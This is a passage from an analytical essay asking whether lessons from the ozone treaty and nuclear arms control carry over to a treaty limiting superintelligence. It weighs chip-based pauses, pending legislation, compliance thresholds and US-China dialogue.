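If having few producers helped to bring about the ozone treaty, it did so alongside other conditions. The lesson applies to AI only if those conditions, or substitutes for them, hold there too. Similarly, a match that lights in a room won't light in space, where there is no oxygen. Philosophers of science call the problem of whether a causal finding holds in a new setting the problem of external validity.

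| What helped with ozone-depleting chemicals | The equivalent for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The largest producer expected to sell replacements at a much higher price | Companies could sell chips that only run approved models, but the demand is untested |
| A law obliged an American regulator to act | Proposed bills in Britain and the United States |
| Existing stocks of halons reduced the need for new production | Existing chips could be used to train banned models |
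| Instruments could detect the chemicals in the air | Large data centres are visible, but small ones and research on algorithms are not |
| A breach did limited damage | One breach might be enough for a catastrophe |

The Berkeley professors' plan, which they call a "hardwired pause", comes closest to supplying a replacement product. Factories would stop making chips that can train leading models and instead make chips that can only run models already approved. Some such chips, with a single model built into the circuits, already exist. They sell poorly because companies replace their models so often, but a pause would make them more attractive. Similarly, in Parson's account of ozone, regulation came first and created the market for substitutes.

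The professors also list as a drawback that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists. That prospect would attract the companies. One of the better explanations for DuPont's support of the ozone treaty is that it expected to profit in a market with few sellers, so the same market power that would require regulation might persuade AI companies to support a treaty. But CFCs were one product among many for their makers, as Jehn notes. Advanced AI is the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and AI chips are the main business of Nvidia, so a limit that went wrong for these companies would do them far more harm.

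AI companies do not yet face the kind of legal pressure that moved American CFC producers. Andrea Miotti's September 2026 article for the British radio station LBC, *Superintelligence is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes a bill to prohibit superintelligence that the MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, and similar legislation announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, and sees growing momentum for them. But a bill has no legal force until it passes, whereas the Clean Air Act already bound the EPA when the NRDC sued it. Companies may still respond to a bill they expect to pass, as DuPont did to the prospect of regulation.

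Halon stocks made it easier to stop producing halons, but if chip production stopped, owners of training chips could keep training with the ones they had, which would defeat the purpose. The professors accept that a pause might not last without a thorough census of existing chips.

The largest difference may be that the ozone treaty can succeed without perfect compliance. Ozone loss depends on the total amount of chemicals in the air, so a treaty that phases out 99.5% of them is a success, and the illegal CFC-11 of the 2010s delayed the recovery without stopping it. Scher's case for a treaty assumes that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. If so, 99.5% of companies could comply and the rest could still cause a disaster by building it. An AI treaty would then need near-universal membership much sooner than the ozone treaty, which took more than twenty years to reach it. People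 who worry about less extreme harms, such as cyberattacks, can accept a treaty with more gaps.

Trade penalties attract outsiders only if joining the treaty ends the penalty. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 without any treaty, and China is the country that an AI treaty most needs as a second member. An offer to relax those controls might work as an incentive, much as access to CFC markets did, but American officials would have to trust the treaty's monitoring enough to give up their existing protection. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would widen the supply chain and make chips harder to track.

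A calculation with invented numbers shows where more evidence would help. Suppose an AI treaty has a 40% chance of success if two claims are both true, and a 10% chance otherwise. The first claim is that having few producers helped the ozone treaty succeed, and the second is that the supporting conditions also hold for AI. If the claims are independent and have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that both are true is 0.24, and the overall chance of success is 0.24 × 40% + 0.76 × 10%, or about 17%.

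| What someone learns | Chance that an AI treaty succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 17% |
| Having few producers certainly helped with ozone | 19% |
| The supporting conditions certainly hold for AI | 34% |

With these numbers, settling every dispute about DuPont would barely change the forecast, but finding out whether chip companies would gain from a limit, or whether inspectors could locate existing chips, could double it. For someone who was already sure about the AI conditions but doubted the ozone history, settling the DuPont disputes would change the forecast more.

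The talks between the United States and China show how little can be inferred from early steps. In November 2024 the two governments agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. Neither is known to have wanted to hand over those decisions, so they probably gave up little by agreeing, though the Korea Times presents the agreement as a precedent. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This announcement looks rather like the Vienna Convention, which also set no limits. But people remember the Vienna Convention because the Montreal Protocol followed it. Many other dialogues have led to nothing, and the ozone case can't show how often one leads to a binding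 limit.

### How writers use the nuclear analogy

Writers on AI treaties cite nuclear weapons in much the same ways. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, offer an existence proof, arguing that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Others use the nuclear record as a recipe and propose copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent for superintelligence in 2023, and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea. The Berkeley professors say only that the nuclear record suggests an agreement is worth trying.

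Nuclear history has an advantage over ozone as evidence because it includes failures as well as successes. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) describes the failure of the Baruch Plan, an early attempt to put nuclear technology under international control through the United Nations, and the test bans and non-proliferation treaty that came later. We can therefore ask what changed in between. Finke stresses the role of fear. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more, and Finke thinks beliefs like this explain why governments accepted inspections they would otherwise have rejected as too intrusive.

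Finke then assumes that governments negotiating over AI would be about as worried as governments were about nuclear war in the 1960s. That is reasonable for his purpose, which is to work out how an agreement should end, because governments that had got as far as negotiating would probably be worried. But the assumption can't be used to predict that they will negotiate. His other evidence is a 2023 statement, signed by leading AI researchers and executives, that compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison with the 1960s would hold only if heads of government shared that view. The CFC case is closer to AI than the nuclear case in terms of ownership, because private companies make CFCs and AI, while governments own nuclear weapons.
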